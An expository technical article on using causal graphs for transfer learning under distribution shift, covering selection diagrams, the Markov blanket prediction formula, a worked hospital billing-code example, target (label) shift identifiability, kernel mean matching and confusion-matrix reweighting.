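# Causal graphs for transfer learning under distribution shift: target shift, transportability and the assumptions behind them

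## Domains, causal graphs and the three assumptions

Transfer learning uses data from one setting to make predictions in another. Most machine learning methods rely on the assumption that the data a model is used on comes from the same distribution as its training data. When the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, a model that was accurate in training may stop being accurate. Researchers can use causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, to work out how much of the old data still applies.

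Suppose one hospital trains a model to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a second hospital installs it. The second hospital may have older patients, a higher rate of pneumonia, or a different X-ray machine. Any of these differences can raise the model's error rate, even if the model is unchanged. Such declines in performance are common in radiology. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 70 of them (81%) did worse on outside data than on data from their own development. Distribution shift may not explain all of these declines, since a lax internal test also makes a model look better than it is.

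The correction needed depends on how the hospitals differ. If pneumonia is simply more frequent at the second hospital, it may look the same on film as before, so the old data on its appearance remain useful. A new X-ray machine changes the appearance but not necessarily the frequency. If everything could differ, the first hospital's records would be useless to the second. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from this last point. People apply findings from one place to another because they judge the two similar enough, and the task is to state exactly which similarities justify doing so.

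### Source and target domains

A domain is a population or setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a city or a period of time. Labelled training data come from one or more source domains, and the model will be used in the target domain. The model predicts the outcome, Y, from the features, X. Many papers call Y the "target variable", but to avoid confusion, "target" here refers only to the domain.

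Usually the source data include both X and Y, and the target data include only X. For example, the second hospital has many X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses yet. This setting is commonly called unsupervised domain adaptation. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) study it mostly with at least two source domains. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) describe the same task as a table with missing values. An extra column holds 0 for source records and 1 for target records, and Y is missing wherever that column holds 1. Their domains are experimental conditions, such as mice with and without a particular gene switched off.

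Unlabelled target data reveal the distribution of the features in the target domain, P(X), and under suitable assumptions P(X) constrains what else can have changed. The problem is harder when there are no target data at all, as when a manufacturer has to ship one model to hospitals it has never seen. Researchers call this domain generalization, and *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) also approaches it with causal tools. Without target data, researchers cannot re-estimate the parts of the distribution that have changed, so the model must rely on what stays the same or on a guess about the change.

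### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has one node for each variable, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If a researcher adds an intermediate step as a new variable, one arrow becomes two. The arrows never form a loop.

Take four variables: age, pneumonia, fever, and a shadow on the X-ray. A simple graph has an arrow from age to pneumonia, one from pneumonia to fever, and one from pneumonia to the shadow. The missing arrows are assumptions as well. With no arrow from age to fever, age can affect fever only by way of pneumonia. (Real medicine is messier.)

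Pearl and Bareinboim attach an equation to every node. Each variable v is a function of its direct causes and of a background factor u, which stands for everything else that influences it:

vᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of vᵢ, uᵢ)

The function and the distribution of uᵢ together fix the conditional distribution of vᵢ given its direct causes. This conditional distribution is the variable's mechanism. If the background factors are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables V is the product of the mechanisms:

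P(V) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

To see why, list the variables so that causes come before effects. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, gives

P(age) · P(pneumonia | age) · P(fever | age, pneumonia) · P(shadow | age, pneumonia, fever)

Now use the graph. Once we fix whether a patient has pneumonia, only the background factor can move fever, and that factor is independent of age. Age therefore drops out of the third term. By the same reasoning, age and fever drop out of the fourth, which leaves

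P(age) · P(pneumonia | age) · P(fever | pneumonia) · P(shadow | pneumonia)

If all four variables are binary, with age recorded as under or over 65, an unrestricted joint distribution takes 15 numbers to specify, while the factorized one takes seven.

For transfer, the factorization's ability to localize change matters more than the saving. A new X-ray machine changes only P(shadow | pneumonia), one of the four factors. An older patient population changes P(age). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an outcome and seven features give eight factors, five of which change between domains. They add that independent changes can be estimated one factor at a time, whereas coupled changes have to be estimated together, in a space of many more dimensions. Prediction then requires recombining the factors into P(Y | X).

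The same distribution can also be factorized in other ways. For any X and Y, P(X, Y) equals both P(Y)P(X | Y) and P(X)P(Y | X). But if Y causes X and only P(Y) changes between domains, one factor changes in the first product, while both normally change in the second. This is why the causal factorization, P(Y)P(X | Y), is preferred when domains differ.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between domains but P(Y | X) stays the same. Under target shift, which many papers call label shift, P(Y) changes between domains but P(X | Y) stays the same.

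### Reading independence from the graph

Deciding what carries over between domains often requires knowing whether two variables are independent given a third. The graphical test for this is d-separation, which is based on three small patterns.

In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C only through B, so A and C are independent once B is known. For example, vaccination lowers the chance of infection, and infection causes fever, so vaccination and fever are statistically dependent. Among infected people, however, vaccination status gives no further information about fever, provided the vaccine does nothing except prevent infection.

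In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. Age, for example, turns hair grey and dulls hearing, so grey hair predicts poor hearing across a whole town but not among people of exactly the same age. Here too, A and C are independent once B is known.

In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, the causes A and C are independent until we know their common effect B, which most people find surprising at first. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Learning how the first coin fell tells us nothing about the second. But suppose a witness reports that at least one coin shows tails. The chance that the second coin shows tails is now two in three. It rises to certainty if we then learn that the first coin shows heads, and returns to one half if we learn that the first shows tails.

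The general test combines these patterns. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A set Z of variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path is in Z;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it causes, directly or through other variables, is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between A and B, Z d-separates them, and A and B are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate. In the pneumonia graph, pneumonia alone d-separates fever from the shadow, because the only path between them is a fork with pneumonia in the middle.

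Under the Markov assumption, d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data. The converse, that independence implies d-separation, requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which can fail when influences cancel. A drug that lowers blood pressure by one route and raises it equally by another would look unrelated to blood pressure, although two paths connect them. A researcher who already has the graph can mostly do without faithfulness, but Magliacane and colleagues assume it because they infer what they need about the graph from data.

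### The three assumptions

The claim at issue comes from section 3.1.1 of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, where one sentence joins three conditions. Suppose that the researcher knows the causal graph behind the data, that no confounder is at work, and that chance alone decides which members of each population enter the sample. In that case, they write, "one can directly benefit from the causal model for transfer learning". More exactly, the conditions are these:

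1. The researcher has the correct causal graph of the measured variables, with every arrow present and pointing the right way.

2. No hidden common causes exist. That is, no unmeasured variable directly causes two or more of the measured ones.

3. Each domain is randomly sampled: whether a unit enters the data does not depend on its values of the variables under study. Let R be an inclusion variable, equal to 1 for units in the sample and 0 for the rest. The condition is then P(V | R = 1) = P(V) within every domain.

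A missing arrow in the graph is a worse error than a superfluous one. Leaving out an arrow means assuming an independence that may be false, and any error carries into every later calculation. A superfluous arrow loses information because it allows for a dependence that does not exist.

The second condition made the background factors independent in the derivation above. It allows any number of unmeasured influences, as long as each acts on only one measured variable. If an unmeasured influence acts on two measured variables, researchers usually draw a two-headed arrow between those variables, and the simple product of mechanisms no longer holds in general.

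For the third condition, *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of job training and earnings. People with higher incomes report their earnings more readily, so the sample misrepresents the population, and collecting more data in the same way does not help. The paper sharply distinguishes this problem from a hidden common cause, which is a fork whose middle variable is unmeasured. Entry into the sample can act as a collider, like the witness to the coins, and the data are conditioned on it because every record has R = 1.

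Data alone seldom settle whether the conditions hold. Pearl and Bareinboim note that causal assumptions cannot be deduced from non-experimental data, and Bareinboim and colleagues say that selection bias can rarely be detected in any kind of study. Zhang and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult to find causal relations based on observational data". Their method uses an augmented graph, which describes how distributions change and whose arrows need not be causal. They mention the three conditions only in passing, to say when a causal graph could be used directly. They do not prove that claim there, so its support has to come from the three works they cite.

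In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim ask when the effect of a treatment, measured by experiment in one population, can be computed for another. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Zhang, Schölkopf, Muandet and Wang consider changes in P(Y), in P(X | Y), or in both, and use causal background knowledge to decide which case applies. In a 2018 conference paper, Magliacane and colleagues look for sets of features that predict the outcome equally well in both domains.

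Not all of these works need the three conditions. The diagrams of Pearl and Bareinboim allow hidden common causes. Magliacane and colleagues also allow them and do not require a known graph, but they make other assumptions instead, including that the change of domain does not act directly on Y. The three conditions together are therefore best read as describing a favourable case, in which they are convenient but not all strictly necessary.

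They are not sufficient for accurate prediction either, which is why the weaker word "benefit" is needed. All three can hold while both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change, and unlabelled target data may then be compatible with many different answers.

Every transfer argument requires knowing which mechanisms differ between domains, such as two hospitals, and even a perfect graph of the variables within one hospital does not show this. Pearl and Bareinboim mark the possible differences by adding nodes to the graph, each with an arrow into a variable whose mechanism may differ. If no such node points at a variable, the researcher is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both domains. In their 2014 paper, they concede that building such a graph takes more knowledge than drawing one for a single population.

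Pearl and Bareinboim use the term "selection variables" for the nodes they add to a causal graph to mark possible differences between domains, and "selection diagram" for the resulting graph. They write S for the added nodes, but Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl use the same letter for entry into the sample. Arrows run from the added nodes into the measured variables, whereas under selective sampling they run from the measured variables into the indicator of entry. From here on, the added nodes are domain nodes, and the indicator of entry is the inclusion variable. Selection diagrams are unrelated to selection bias, which arises when inclusion depends on the variables under study.

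## How a causal graph shows which parts of a distribution carry over

Once a researcher has marked where two domains may differ, the causal graph shows which of those differences affect the prediction.

### Marking the differences

The domain nodes of Pearl and Bareinboim cover differences both in a variable's function f and in the distribution of its background factor u. Their values therefore account for every difference between the two populations. If P is the source distribution, P* the target distribution, and s* the values that the domain nodes take in the target domain, then

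P*(v) = P(v | s*)

An unnecessary domain node only prevents the researcher from reusing some data, while a missing one can make the answer wrong. The approach also assumes that both domains have the same graph. Pearl and Bareinboim set aside the extreme case in which a cause in one population is an effect in the other.

If the source and target domains share a graph, P* factorizes the same way as P. Source data can supply every factor whose variable has no domain node pointing to it, and the remaining factors need target data or further assumptions.

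### Why mechanisms might change separately

The expectation that only a few mechanisms will differ comes from a separate idea about how causes work, not from the factorization. The factorization holds for both P and P*, but two distributions can have the same graph without having a single factor in common.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) consider one cause and one effect. They assume that P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), and that if one of them changes, there is no reason to believe the other changes at the same time. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The basic process may be stable across species even though the genomes differ, so a model of it might work on a new species.

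*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but P(temperature | altitude) may be fairly similar because it reflects the same physics. P(altitude | temperature) is not stable in this way.

The idea extends to any number of variables. Changing one mechanism does not change the others, a property often called modularity, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The "sparse mechanism shift" is a further hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of its causal factors.

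The graph alone does not imply that causal mechanisms change independently; this is a further assumption. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen derive the factorization from the absence of loops and hidden common causes, then introduce independent mechanisms as an additional principle. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) explicitly assumes that changes in different mechanisms are independent and that each mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) says only that "it is believed" that mechanisms typically change independently.

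Some philosophers deny that modularity holds for all causal systems. Cartwright argues, against Pearl, Daniel Hausman, James Woodward and others, that there can be causality without it. She continued the dispute in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002). Hausman and Woodward replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), where they concede that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it. Transfer does not depend on settling this dispute, since a researcher needs modularity only for the system at hand.

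Mechanisms in a modular system can change separately, but one decision can still change several of them. For example, a hospital short of money might buy a cheaper test and also press its staff to record more billable diagnoses. The calculation below still holds as long as domain nodes mark both mechanisms. It requires unmarked mechanisms to be the same across domains, but it does not require marked ones to change independently. Independence matters more for estimating the changes and for judging whether it is reasonable to leave a mechanism unmarked.

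### The prediction formula

Let x be the values of all the features for one patient. By the definition of conditional probability,

P*(y | x) = P*(x, y) / Σ P*(x, y′)

where the sum runs over every value y′ that the outcome can take. Now write the joint probability as a product of mechanisms, and sort the factors by whether they contain y. The outcome appears in its own mechanism, P*(y | causes of y). It also appears in the mechanism of each of its children, which are the variables that Y directly causes. It appears nowhere else, because every other mechanism concerns a variable that is neither Y nor a direct effect of Y. If K is the product of these other factors, then

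P*(x, y) = P*(y | causes of y) · ∏ P*(child | its causes) · K

K has the same value whichever y′ we put in. It therefore multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and cancels:

P*(y | x) ∝ P*(y | causes of y) · ∏ P*(child | its causes)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for each value of the outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

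So only the mechanisms of Y and its children matter for the prediction. The formula also shows that the only features that matter are the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These features are the Markov blanket of Y, and once we know their values, no other feature helps to predict Y. The other causes of an effect belong to the blanket because they change what we can infer about Y from that effect. For example, if some brands of test kit give more false alarms than others, the brand affects how seriously to take a positive result, even though it has nothing to do with who is ill.

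Zhang and colleagues reach the same simplification. Five mechanisms change in their example, but two cancel because one belongs to a cause of Y and the other to a feature outside Y's Markov blanket. The remaining three are the mechanisms of Y and two of its three children. Two of the seven features drop out of the prediction.

Their method has to infer the changes from unlabelled target data, so they also assume that the changes are independent. Otherwise, a change in an irrelevant mechanism could be evidence of a change in a relevant one. For example, if hospitals with older patients also tended to have worse tests, the age distribution would help predict how good the test is. The irrelevant factor would still cancel from the formula, but it would help estimate the factors that remain.

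### A billing code that stops working

Suppose that age (A) causes a disease (Y), and that the disease causes both a test result (T) and a billing code (B). Each variable is 0 or 1, with A = 1 for patients over 65. In the source hospital:

- 40% of patients over 65 have the disease;
- the test is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the well;
- the billing code appears for 90% of the sick and 5% of the well.

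For a patient over 65 with a negative test whose bill carries the code, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.072 for sick and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027 for well. The probability of disease is 0.072 / 0.099, or 0.73, because the code is stronger evidence for disease than the negative test is against it.

The target hospital differs only in its billing. Staff there enter the code for half of all patients, whether sick or well. The two products become 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27, and the correct probability is 0.04 / 0.31, or 0.13. A model trained in the source hospital would still output 0.73.

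A model trained without the billing code would give the right probability for this patient. With only age and the test, the products are 0.08 and 0.54 in both hospitals, which again gives 0.13.

Suppose each model classifies a patient as sick when the predicted probability exceeds one half. Among patients over 65 in the source hospital, the model with all three features is right 93% of the time, and the model without the billing code is right 86% of the time. In the target hospital, the second model is still right 86% of the time, but the first falls to 50%, because its prediction for these patients always follows the billing code, which is no better than chance there. Someone who compared the two models only on source data would therefore choose the one that does worse in the target hospital.

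This table shows how other changes affect the same patient. In each row, only one thing differs from the source hospital.

| Difference in the target hospital | Mechanism that changes | Correct probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are over 65 | A | 0.73 |
| 20% of patients over 65 have the disease, not 40% | Y | 0.50 |
| The test detects 95% of the sick, not 80% | T | 0.40 |
| The code appears for half of the sick and half of the well | B | 0.13 |

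### What to do in each case

If neither Y's mechanism nor the mechanisms of its children change, then P*(y | x) = P(y | x), and the source model remains correct. This is covariate shift. The mix of patients may be very different, with more old people and therefore more disease overall, but the probability of disease for a patient with given features stays the same.

The model does have to use the relevant features. Suppose that 10% of patients under 65 have the disease, and that a model uses only the test. A positive test means a 60% chance of disease in a hospital where 20% of patients are over 65, and an 80% chance where 80% are. Including age in the model cancels the effect of the change in ages, which otherwise appears as a change in how common the disease is.

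Schölkopf and colleagues also point out that, with finite data, a simple model may fit well where source patients are common but badly where target patients are common. The usual remedy is to give more weight to source records that resemble the target population, but this cannot help with kinds of patients who never appear in the source data.

If Y's mechanism changes, the researcher can keep the source estimates for Y's children but must replace P(Y | causes of Y). When Y has no causes in the graph, this is target shift, and unlabelled target data are often enough to estimate the new P(Y).

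If a child's mechanism changes, the researcher can either re-estimate it or drop the child from the model. Dropping works because the child's probabilities sum to one, so summing over its values removes the factor. The researcher must also drop anything the child causes. If the billing code triggers a letter to the patient, the letter carries the same unreliable information as the code.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the general rule for cases where there are no hidden common causes, Y's own mechanism is unchanged, and the researcher knows the graph and which mechanisms changed. Among the sets of features whose relation to Y is invariant, the most accurate contains everything except the children of Y whose mechanisms changed and the descendants of those children. In the paper's example, the outcome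 is skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms, and the populations differ in skin tone, which affects one of the symptoms. The best invariant model uses both causes and the other symptom. A model that used only the causes would also be invariant, but it would be less accurate because it would leave out an informative symptom.

D-separation leads to the same conclusions. A domain node that points at age reaches the disease only through age, so including age in the model blocks the path. If the domain node points at the billing code, the code is a collider because the disease also points at it, and the path is blocked unless the model includes the code. Nothing can block an arrow from a domain node directly into Y.

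Dropping a child has a price if its new mechanism is still informative. Had the target hospital's codes been merely less reliable, they would still have been worth using, and sometimes unlabelled data are enough to re-estimate them. In the example, the probability of disease for patients over 65 is 0.84 after a positive test and 0.13 after a negative one, and both figures carry over. Let b₁ and b₀ be the unknown shares of sick and well patients who receive the code in the target hospital. Then

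0.84 b₁ + 0.16 b₀ = share with the code among those who test positive

0.13 b₁ + 0.87 b₀ = share with the code among those who test negative

The hospital can count both shares without diagnosing anyone. Both are 0.5, and the only solution is b₁ = b₀ = 0.5, so the code is useless. This result depends on the assumption that the mechanisms of the disease and the test haven't changed. If they change too, there are more unknowns, and the equations may not have a single solution.

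### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues use "causal prediction" for predicting an effect from its causes, and "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effects. Anticausal prediction is common. When someone writes a 7, their intention to write that digit causes the image, and software that reads the digit has to infer the intention from the image. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), this line of work began with the intuition that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be invariant. The researchers later noticed that many classifiers predict causes from effects.

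In causal prediction, Y has no children among the features, so the formula reduces to one factor, P*(y | x), which a change in P(X) does not affect. In anticausal prediction, the formula becomes Bayes' rule, P*(y | x) ∝ P*(y) · P*(x | y), so a change in P(Y) changes P*(y | x). Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) first and computing P(Y | X) from it.

The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled data help. If X causes Y, and cause and mechanism are independent, then P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), and more unlabelled examples should not help. If Y causes X, they might. In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015) find no better option than averaging the conditional distributions from the source domains when X causes Y and the mechanism P(Y | X) has changed in an unknown way. When Y causes X and P(X | Y) has changed,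 it may be possible to infer the change from the target features, given suitable assumptions about its form.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction about unlabelled data by re-analysing other people's experiments. The largest comparison covered 31 regression datasets, of which they judged seven to be anticausal or confounded and nine to be causal. Adding unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal or confounded datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference in most of the causal ones (p = 0.65). Among 26 classification datasets, the self-training method did not significantly improve results on the three causal ones but helped on several of the others.

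This weakly supports the independence of cause and mechanism. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and there were few causal ones. A p-value of 0.0156 is also the smallest their test can produce with seven datasets. The experiments concern learning within one population, so they are only indirect evidence about whether mechanisms stay the same in another.

Many real tasks mix the two directions, as the billing example does. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) studies disease prediction from risk factors and symptoms when only the distribution of risk factors changes between domains. The formula then contains two invariant mechanisms, P(disease | risk factors) and P(symptoms | disease). Chained together, they predict which symptoms go with which risk factors, and we can test that prediction on unlabelled patients from either domain. On synthetic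 data, using unlabelled patients this way significantly reduced classification errors. A domain arrow into the symptoms would make P(symptoms | disease) differ between domains, for the same reason as with the billing code.

### Where the three assumptions enter

The researcher uses knowledge of the graph to sort the factors by whether they contain the disease (Y). A researcher who thought the billing code (B) caused the disease would treat P(Y | A, B) as a mechanism, with A for age, and might carry it over to the target hospital unchanged. If billing staff also take age into account, the factor for the code should be P(B | Y, A), and a graph without an arrow from age to the code gives the wrong factor.

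Kostin and colleagues note that source data alone cannot show whether a set of features will be invariant in the target domain, so we need other knowledge to place the domain nodes. In the billing example, we could not learn from the first hospital's records how the second hospital assigns its codes.

The assumption that there are no hidden common causes is needed one step earlier, to write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms. Suppose that patients who see a specialist are tested and billed more carefully, and that nobody records who saw one. The test result and the billing code are then dependent even among patients with the same disease status, so multiplying P(T | Y) by P(B | Y) gives the wrong joint probability. If the second hospital has fewer specialists, P(T | Y) and P(B | Y) also both change, even though the test and the billing rules are the same.

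The factorization still holds if an unmeasured variable, such as a gene, affects only the disease. But if the gene is more common in the target population, P(Y | A) changes, and the graph needs a domain node pointing at Y. So whether a mechanism is invariant depends partly on which variables the researcher has measured.

The researcher needs random sampling to estimate the factors from data, because otherwise the frequencies in the records may not match the mechanisms. Suppose the source hospital keeps records only of patients with a positive test or a billing code. Among all its well patients, 5% have the code, but among the well patients on record, 34% do. A researcher who put 0.34 into the formula would be using a figure that depends on which patients the hospital keeps on record, when the formula needs the rate at which all well patients receive the code.

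The supplementary material to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* notes that the paper's transfer method treats the dataset label as a common cause of X and Y. If the label were instead a common effect, as when patients end up in a dataset because of their symptoms and diagnosis, estimating P*(Y | X) would require a different procedure.

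## Target shift: when only the frequency of the outcome changes

When the outcome has no causes in the graph, its mechanism is simply P(Y). If no other mechanism differs between domains, the graph with its domain node is a chain:

domain → Y → X

In target shift, the only path from the domain node to the features X passes through Y, so Y d-separates the two and P(X | Y) is invariant. X can stand for any number of features, with arrows among them, as long as none of them causes Y and no domain node points at them. In covariate shift, the chain is domain → X → Y, so P(Y | X) is invariant instead.

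Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of X-rays for several months from August, then 5% in one week of January. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. If pneumonia has become more common in winter but looks the same on X-rays, this is target shift. Target shift can also arise in computer vision, where researchers often train on equal numbers of images from each class, then use the model where some classes are rare.

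Under target shift, a model's error rates within each class stay the same. A test that detects 80% of the sick in the source domain also detects 80% of them in the target domain, but the probability of disease after a positive result changes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this to prediction sets, which list the outcomes that remain plausible for a case. Suppose a researcher uses source patients with a given disease to set a threshold, so that the sets include that disease for 90% of them. The 90% guarantee then also holds for target patients with that disease, without any estimate of how common it has become. Coverage over all patients may still change because the mix of classes changes.

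### Solving for the new frequency

Let Y be a disease and X a test that is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the well. In the source hospital, 10% of patients have the disease. The share of positive tests is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the probability of disease after a positive test is 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47.

In the target hospital, 38% of tests are positive, and nobody has diagnosed any patients yet. If q is the unknown frequency of the disease there, and P(X | Y) is invariant, then

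0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.38

The solution is q = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease after a positive test is now 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.38, or 0.84. After a negative test it is 0.13, up from 0.02.

A hospital that has only a model's predicted probabilities can correct them directly. Let w(y) = P*(y) / P(y) be the ratio of the target frequency of an outcome to its source frequency. Under target shift,

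P*(y | x) ∝ w(y) · P(y | x)

Here w is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for the sick and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for the well. Multiplying 0.47 by 4 and 0.53 by 0.67, then scaling the results to add up to one, again gives 0.84.

If the hospital instead assumed covariate shift, it would keep the source probabilities of 0.47 and 0.024 and infer from the same tests that 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.024 = 0.19 of its patients are sick. The estimate is therefore 40% or 19%, depending on which conditional distribution the hospital assumes is invariant.

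### When the solution is unique

For any number of classes, the equation to solve is

P*(x) = Σ P(x | y) · P*(y)

where the sum runs over the values of y. The source data supply P(x | y), and the unlabelled target data supply P*(x).

The solution is unique under two conditions. First, every outcome that occurs in the target domain must also occur in the source domain (the support condition). If a disease appears only in the target domain, for example, the source data contain no records of what its features look like. Second, the class distributions P(X | Y = y) must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) calls linear independence a standard assumption that guarantees identifiability, and *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) requires it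 for the problem to be well posed.

To see why linear independence is enough, suppose that two sets of frequencies, q and q′, both solve the equation. Subtracting one version from the other gives

Σ (q(y) − q′(y)) · P(x | y) = 0 for every x

If the class distributions are linearly independent, this sum can be zero only when every coefficient is zero, so q and q′ are the same.

With two classes, the condition requires only that the features have different distributions in the sick and the well, but with three it can fail even when all three distributions differ. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of patients with bacterial pneumonia, 45% with viral pneumonia and 10% of the well. Viral patients then produce the same results as a group that is half bacterial and half well. If 38% of tests are positive, 40% of patients may have bacterial pneumonia and none viral, or 80% may have viral pneumonia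 and none bacterial. A single yes-or-no feature cannot determine the frequencies of three classes, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

An equation with a unique solution can still give poor estimates. An error of one percentage point in the share of positive tests moves q by 1.4 points when the detection and false-alarm rates are 80% and 10%, but by 10 points when they are 50% and 40%.

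For a continuous outcome such as temperature, the sum becomes an integral, and a condition called completeness replaces linear independence. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, state that under this condition, if a function of the outcome has an average of zero given every value of the features, the function itself must be zero.

### Kernel mean matching

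*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, the target-shift paper behind Zhang and colleagues' claim, covers categorical and continuous outcomes. It assumes that P(X | Y) is invariant and that the support condition holds. It also directly assumes uniqueness, meaning that only one distribution of Y, combined with P(X | Y), reproduces the target distribution of the features.

The method gives each source record a weight β(y) based on its outcome, and chooses the weights so that the distribution of the reweighted source features matches that of the target features. Kernel methods can compare these distributions without estimating their densities, which is hard when there are many features. They map each x to a long vector φ(x) of functions of x, and represent a distribution by the average of these vectors. A kernel function gives the inner product of any two such vectors without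 computing the vectors themselves. With some kernels, called characteristic, two distributions have the same average vector only if they are identical.

The weights then solve this problem:

minimize ‖ Σ β(y) · P(y) · E[φ(X) | y] − E*[φ(X)] ‖²

subject to β(y) ≥ 0 and an average weight of one in the source domain. E and E* denote averages in the source and target domains, and for a continuous outcome the sum is an integral.

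According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Under the assumptions above and with a characteristic kernel, the solution is the true ratio P*(y) / P(y). The true ratio makes the distance zero. Any other weights that did so would define a second distribution of Y that reproduces the target features, which the uniqueness assumption rules out.

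With finite data, the problem becomes a quadratic program. Take n labelled source records and m unlabelled target records. Let K contain the kernel values between pairs of source feature vectors, K_c those between target and source feature vectors, and L those between pairs of source outcomes. Let S = (L + λnI)⁻¹L, where λ is a small smoothing constant and I is the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, the squared distance is

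(1/n²) βᵀSᵀKSβ − (2/nm) 1ᵀK_cSβ

where β now lists the weights of the n source records, and 1 is a vector of ones. The matrix S pools the weights of records with similar outcomes. If the outcome is a class, S comes close to replacing each weight by the average for its class. The objective is quadratic and the limits on the weights are linear, so standard software can find the minimum.

The last step is to train a model on the source data, multiplying each record's contribution to the error by its weight. In the hospital example, each sick patient counts as four and each well patient as two thirds. This works because P(x, y) · P*(y) / P(y) equals P(x | y) · P*(y), which is the joint distribution in the target domain. The weighted average error over source patients therefore estimates the average error over target patients.

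Zhang, Schölkopf, Muandet and Wang tested their framework on synthetic and real-world datasets and reported that it was effective. This is early evidence, and better predictions on real data would not prove that only P(Y) had changed.

Lipton and colleagues argue that the approach scales poorly to large datasets, although the abstract describes it as suitable for high-dimensional problems. For n records, the method has to build and invert an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, and they could not run the original code on more than about 8,000 records. In their experiments on handwritten digits, its estimates also improved more slowly with extra data than those of their own method.

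### Estimating frequencies from a classifier's output

Researchers can compare a classifier's outputs instead of the features themselves. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, but a classifier reduces it to one predicted class, or to one probability per class. Because this output depends on Y only through X, its distribution given Y is invariant if P(X | Y) is.

Lipton and colleagues use the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. Their algorithm has five steps:

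1. Split the labelled source data in half, and train a classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, compute the matrix C, whose entry C(i, j) is the share of records with predicted class i and true class j.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target data, and let μ(i) be the share of records with predicted class i.
4. Solve Cw = μ for the ratios w(j) = P*(j) / P(j). If C is too close to being non-invertible, set every ratio to one.
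5. Change any negative ratios to zero, and retrain the classifier with the ratios as weights.

If the hospital uses the test result itself as the predicted class, the equations in step 4 are

0.08 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.38

0.02 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.62

The solution is again w₁ = 4 for the sick and w₀ = 0.67 for the well.

The classifier doesn't have to be unbiased or accurate, because the matrix C measures its mistakes. But C must be invertible, and it isn't if the classifier cannot distinguish certain classes at all. Lipton and colleagues then suggest using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, or merging those classes.

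They prove that the estimates converge to the true ratios as both datasets grow. With n source records, m target records and k classes, the squared error is, with high probability, at most

(c / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is close to zero when the classifier barely separates some classes. The term with n remains however many unlabelled records the target domain supplies. The error bound also grows with the size of the true ratios. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend training on equal numbers of each class if the future frequencies are unknown. After submitting their paper, they learned of a forerunner of the estimator in epidemiology, from 1966.

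The other common approach, expectation-maximization, goes back to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002. It starts from the source frequencies. It then repeatedly updates each target patient's predicted probabilities, using the formula above with the current estimate of w, and averages them over all target patients to get new frequencies.

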